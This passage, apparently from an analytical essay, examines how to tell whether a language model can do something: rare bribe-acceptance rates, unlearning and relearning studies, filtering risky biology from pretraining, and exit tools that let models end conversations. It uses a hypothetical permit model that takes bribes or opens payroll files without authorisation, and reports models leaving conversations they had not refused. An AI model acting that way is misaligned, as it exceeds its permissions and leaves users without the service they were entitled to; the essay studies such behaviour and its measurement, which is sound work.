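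The example also makes it hard to say when an action is unavailable. At any temperature above zero, every string of text has some probability unless the software discards the least likely candidates. If any nonzero probability makes an action available, every action that can be put into words is available to the program that picks words at random. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) deals with a similar problem by using two thresholds for a model's chance of solving a task. Below the lower threshold, which is tiny, success is effectively impossible. Above the higher one, the model can solve the task reliably. Between the two, it may solve the task by a lucky guess.

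Those thresholds suit problems that the model is trying to solve. They would make a compliance rate of 1 in 400 look like a lucky guess, but the permit model's rate is low because it hardly ever tries to move the contractor up, not because it tries and fails. To find out whether it would succeed, the developer could ask it to move up an applicant with a genuine emergency. If it does this correctly every time, it has all the skill that accepting the bribe requires, and the only remaining uncertainty is whether it would use that skill for a bribe.

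A low rate can still matter a lot. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, point out that we may call a dog aggressive as a precaution even if it has only a small chance of attacking. If the office received 100,000 notes like the contractor's, a model that complied one time in 400 would accept about 250 of them.

### Hidden or gone

Training on human preferences usually aims to change what a model does. Developers sometimes also want to remove the influence of particular training data, for instance because someone has a legal right to have data about them erased. *Machine unlearning* is a family of methods for making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain material. Ideally, the result matches a model trained without that material from the start, but retraining a large model is usually too expensive, so developers adjust the existing one.

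Many of these methods only make certain outputs less likely. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", argues that this is a different goal from unlearning. A model that no longer repeats a passage may still retain its content, and a model trained without the passage might produce something similar because it learned the same facts from other sources. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, also separates methods meant to remove information from those meant to suppress it, and notes that complete removal is hard to guarantee.

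Before 2025, several research teams had found that a little further training could restore knowledge a model seemed to have lost. One team described ordinary further training as putting a thin "wrapper" around capabilities that remain underneath.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested six unlearning methods on Yi-6B, a model with about six billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Before unlearning, the model scored 78.9 per cent on the material they wanted it to forget. One method lowered this to between 66 and 71 per cent, depending on how aggressively they applied it. After brief further training on the same material, the score rose to about 77 per cent. Xu and colleagues conclude that the information was still in the model after unlearning.

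Two features of this experiment weaken the conclusion. Some of the methods had lowered the score by only a few points, so there was little to recover. The further training also used the forgotten material itself, so the model might have learned it again instead of recovering retained knowledge. Xu and colleagues also measured the models' internal activity and found evidence that much of the original structure survived. But to distinguish recovery from new learning, we need to know how quickly a model that never had the knowledge would acquire it.

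Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, made that comparison. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. They gave the same lessons to a new network that started from random numbers. There were now three models with nearly the same behaviour:

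| Model | Had it learned Korean before? | How fast it learned Korean in the test |
|---|---|---|
| English-only model | No | Slowly |
| New network copying its outputs | No | About as slowly |
| Formerly bilingual model copying its outputs | Yes | Much faster |

Lee and colleagues tested all three by training them on Korean text for up to 500 steps. They got a similar result when they repeated the experiment with arithmetic, using models that had or had not learned to multiply and divide. A model could therefore match the behaviour of an ignorant model without being as ignorant.

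This is the closest anyone has come to testing the case of two clerks who act alike now but have different pasts. The different pasts made a difference that no ordinary question would reveal. Earlier training sped up the bilingual model's learning of Korean only through the traces it left in the model's parameters. An exact copy of those parameters would learn Korean just as fast, even if a faulty disk had produced it by chance.

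Lee and colleagues used the same finding to make unlearning more thorough. They applied standard unlearning methods to a model and then trained a new network to copy its outputs. The new network kept most of the wanted skills but usually relearned the unwanted ones much more slowly. Copying worked less well when the original unlearning had been poor. In the arithmetic experiment, one method left the model with 62 per cent accuracy on the sums it was supposed to keep, compared with 80 per cent for another method, and copies of the first model also did worse.

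If the formerly bilingual model relearns Korean quickly, that may show only that it had a head start, not that it could handle Korean all along. A colleague of the clerk's who spoke Finnish until she was five and has since forgotten every word might relearn it faster than the clerk could learn it, but she is no more able to answer a Finnish caller this morning. Harding and Sharadin say that if a very small amount of training makes a model succeed, this is indirect evidence that it already had the capability. That is reasonable when the training is too brief to teach the skill. But they also hold that training produces a new model, so the new model's success can't prove what the old one was able to do.

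### Three kinds of model with known pasts

Researchers could interpret such evidence more easily if they could first try their tests on models whose contents they already knew. To build such models, Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, invented 156 people and gave each a birthplace from a list of 12 cities. He taught two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the birthplaces of 108 of these people, then tried to make the models forget 48 of those birthplaces.

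For comparison, he trained versions that had never learned those 48 birthplaces. He also made versions that he knew still contained the birthplaces, by applying unlearning only to the upper layers of the network. This left the lower layers exactly as they were before unlearning, so they still held whatever they had encoded about the birthplaces, even though the model no longer gave them as answers.

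Kaleem compared tests for telling a model that was hiding the birthplaces from one that had never learned them. Kaleem scored each test on a scale where 0.5 means it separates the two models no better than chance and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Ordinary and reworded questions scored only 0.51 to 0.58. Tests that used the models' internal activity, or measured how quickly they relearned, scored 0.65 to 1.00.

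One of these internal tests was a *probe*, a simple classifier used to predict the city from the network's internal activity. In the relearning test, Kaleem avoided reteaching the answers by training a model further on half of the forgotten people and then asking about the other half, whose birthplaces were not in that training.

When he tested models that standard unlearning methods had treated as a whole, different tests gave conflicting results. The table shows the main pattern for negative preference optimisation, a method that penalises a model for giving the answers it originally gave.

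| Model | Gives the right city | A probe finds the city | Relearns quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned the city | Rarely | No better than chance | No |
| City deliberately left in the lower layers | Rarely | Often | Yes |
| Unlearned as a whole | Rarely | About as often as in a model that never learned it | Yes, though usually less quickly than when the city was deliberately left in |

A developer would conclude from the probe alone that the knowledge was gone, and from relearning alone that something remained. Both conclusions could be right, because the training may have destroyed the pattern that the probe detects while leaving the parameters close to where they were when the model knew the city. In that case, the model has lost more than its inclination to answer, but it still differs from a model that never knew the city.

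The unlearned models could also be identified by the very low probabilities they gave to the right answers. A model with no information about a person has no basis for rating his true birthplace less likely than other cities. Kaleem measured this with the logarithm of the probability a model gave to the right city, which falls further below zero as the probability shrinks. For GPT-2, it averaged −9.0 in a model that had never learned the answers and between −28 and −46 in the unlearned ones. Part of the drop was general damage, because the unlearned models also gave lower probabilities to the birthplaces of people whom no model had learned about. But the drop was larger for the people whose birthplaces had been unlearned.

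The unlearned models avoided the right answer, which a model that had never learned it would sometimes guess by chance. This is good evidence that training suppressed an answer the models once had, but weaker evidence that they could still give it.

Kaleem used models that are tiny by current standards, taught them one-word facts, and deliberately built in only one kind of hiding. He compared relearning with only one model that had never been taught the facts, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Still, even in models this simple, a thousand wrong answers would not show whether the model lacked the right one.

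*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability *latent* if someone can bring it out by prompting or by steering a model's internal activity, and *absent* if the model needs training to acquire it. The unlearned models don't fit neatly into either category. If nothing short of training will bring out the birthplace, it is absent by this definition, but the model needs less training to learn it than one that never knew it. Training can therefore remove an option gradually, making an act rarer and harder to bring out, and eventually leaving the model with only a head start in relearning it.

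### A subject left out of training

If knowledge is so hard to remove from a model, developers might do better to keep it out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by leaving one subject out of pretraining. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model received all the text. For others, a filter first removed documents that seemed to concern a part of biology with possible dangerous uses. The strictest filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9 per cent in a shorter final stage.

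To measure what the models knew, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. A model could do well on these without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, while random guessing would score 25. This is the kind of coincidence that concerns Harding and Sharadin. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder test of 1,076 questions, in which a model had to rate each answer separately and couldn't compare it with the others.

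On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge and common sense were about as good as those of the model trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, but the models remained ignorant of it through up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens. Existing safeguards added after pretraining failed with less than a tenth as much training.

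In this case, the model's history left it without a capability, not just without the inclination to use one. Similarly, the clerk can't answer the Finnish caller, however much she wants to. This is because she lacks the knowledge and can't produce it by deciding to, and it has nothing to do with determinism.

The ignorance was also quite narrow. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it and did well. They could still read a text and answer questions about it, and lacked only the facts. A Finnish phrase book would help the clerk in the same way, though probably not as much.

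The evidence has other limits. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when the unfiltered model got half of the public questions right, so their models were weaker than others of the same size. They tested one subject area, mostly with multiple-choice questions. They acknowledge that someone with better methods might get more out of the filtered models than they did, and that 10,000 steps isn't much training for a determined person with good data.

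Filtering seems to work less well on propensities. Other researchers had left out toxic or otherwise harmful text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to lead into bad behaviour than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model won't learn precise scientific facts if it never sees the few documents that contain them, but it doesn't need any special knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request.

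If this is right, whether the developer can prevent an act by leaving out training data depends on the kind of act. She could probably train a permit model with no knowledge of virology, but she couldn't make it unable to accept a bribe in the same way. Accepting one only requires moving a name up a list, which the model must be able to do to be useful. Leaving out every text about bribery might even make it worse at recognising a bribe.

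### Adding a way out

The software around a model can also remove an option or supply one. Suppose the office installs a filter that blocks any of the model's messages that would change the queue. If the filter never fails, the system as a whole can't move the contractor up. Harding and Sharadin would say that the model keeps its general capability and that the filter masks it, as packing foam masks the fragility of a glass.

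By contrast, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat interfaces (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations*, 2025). It intended the feature for rare, extreme cases in which a user is persistently harmful or abusive, and developed it mainly as part of its work on the possible welfare of AI systems. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether the models have any moral status.

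Before this change, a Claude model in the chat interface could write "This conversation is over", but the user could still send another message and get a reply. Retraining the model could not have fixed that, because the interface kept the conversation open whatever the model wrote. Once the interface could close conversations, a model with the same parameters as before could end one, though it still could not do so in a program without the feature. The model had lacked an opportunity rather than a skill, like the tennis player who has no racquet.

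A model that can end a conversation won't necessarily do so. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* explains that the feature is for use as a last resort, after the model has refused several times, or when a user asks to end the conversation. The reporter tried to get the model to do this, but it kept responding. The reporter may not have been abusive enough, or the model may have been unlikely to leave, so this doesn't show that the model couldn't have left.

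*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) describes a more systematic test. The researchers had various models continue conversations from real users and tested three ways of letting them leave: a tool the model could use, a phrase it could write, and a question asking whether it wanted to go. The models left between 0.28 and 32 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the method. After correcting for answers that only looked like a wish to leave, the researchers estimated rates of 0.06 to 7 per cent in ordinary use.

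The rates also changed with the wording of the offer, so there may be no single answer to how strongly a model is disposed to leave. Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish the strength of a disposition (how likely it is to show itself in suitable conditions) from its robustness (how wide the range of those conditions is). A dog that sits every time its master tells it to but ignores everyone else has a strong disposition that isn't very robust. The same may be true of a model that often leaves when someone asks whether it wants to but seldom uses a tool for leaving, though the model may only be agreeing with the question.

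Leaving also differed from refusing. Depending on the model and method, up to 13 per cent of the continued conversations ended with the model leaving although it hadn't refused the corresponding request. A model's refusal rate on a separate set of test cases didn't appear to predict how often it left. Prompts designed to get around refusals made models refuse less but tended to make them leave more. So if the developer of the permit model measured only its refusals, she might conclude that it was willing to do work it would have left if it could.

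This bears on the worry that a model can refuse work but can't get out of it. An exit that works at least lets the model end the conversation. But the company provides the exit and limits when the model should use it, so a model's staying is not good evidence that it consents to everything it does.

### One act and a thousand refusals

Suppose the developer trained the permit model to work only on the queue, but in one test it opens the office's payroll files without authorisation. By Maier's Performance Principle, opening them was an option in that run, so training had not removed that option.

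One such run, accurately recorded, is enough to prove this. It doesn't prove a reliable capability, since a system can succeed once by luck. Repeated success under varied conditions makes luck a poor explanation. The act also doesn't show what the model was directed at. To find that out, testers would have to change the circumstances and see whether the model's behaviour changed with them.

A failure to observe an act is harder to interpret. If the permit model refuses in 1,000 independent samples at temperature 1, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that it accepts this note less than 0.3 per cent of the time. This estimates the model's propensity to accept that note at that setting, and the true rate could still be 1 in 400. Refusals of many different bribes would be better evidence of how the model will behave in the office, but even a very low acceptance rate wouldn't show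 that it can't accept a bribe.

To show that, she would need evidence that the model lacks something the act requires. For virology, she could cite what she left out of its training, its chance-level scores, and how slowly it learns the subject. For the bribe, though, the best evidence is that the model correctly moves up applicants who have real emergencies, which shows that it can do what the contractor wanted.
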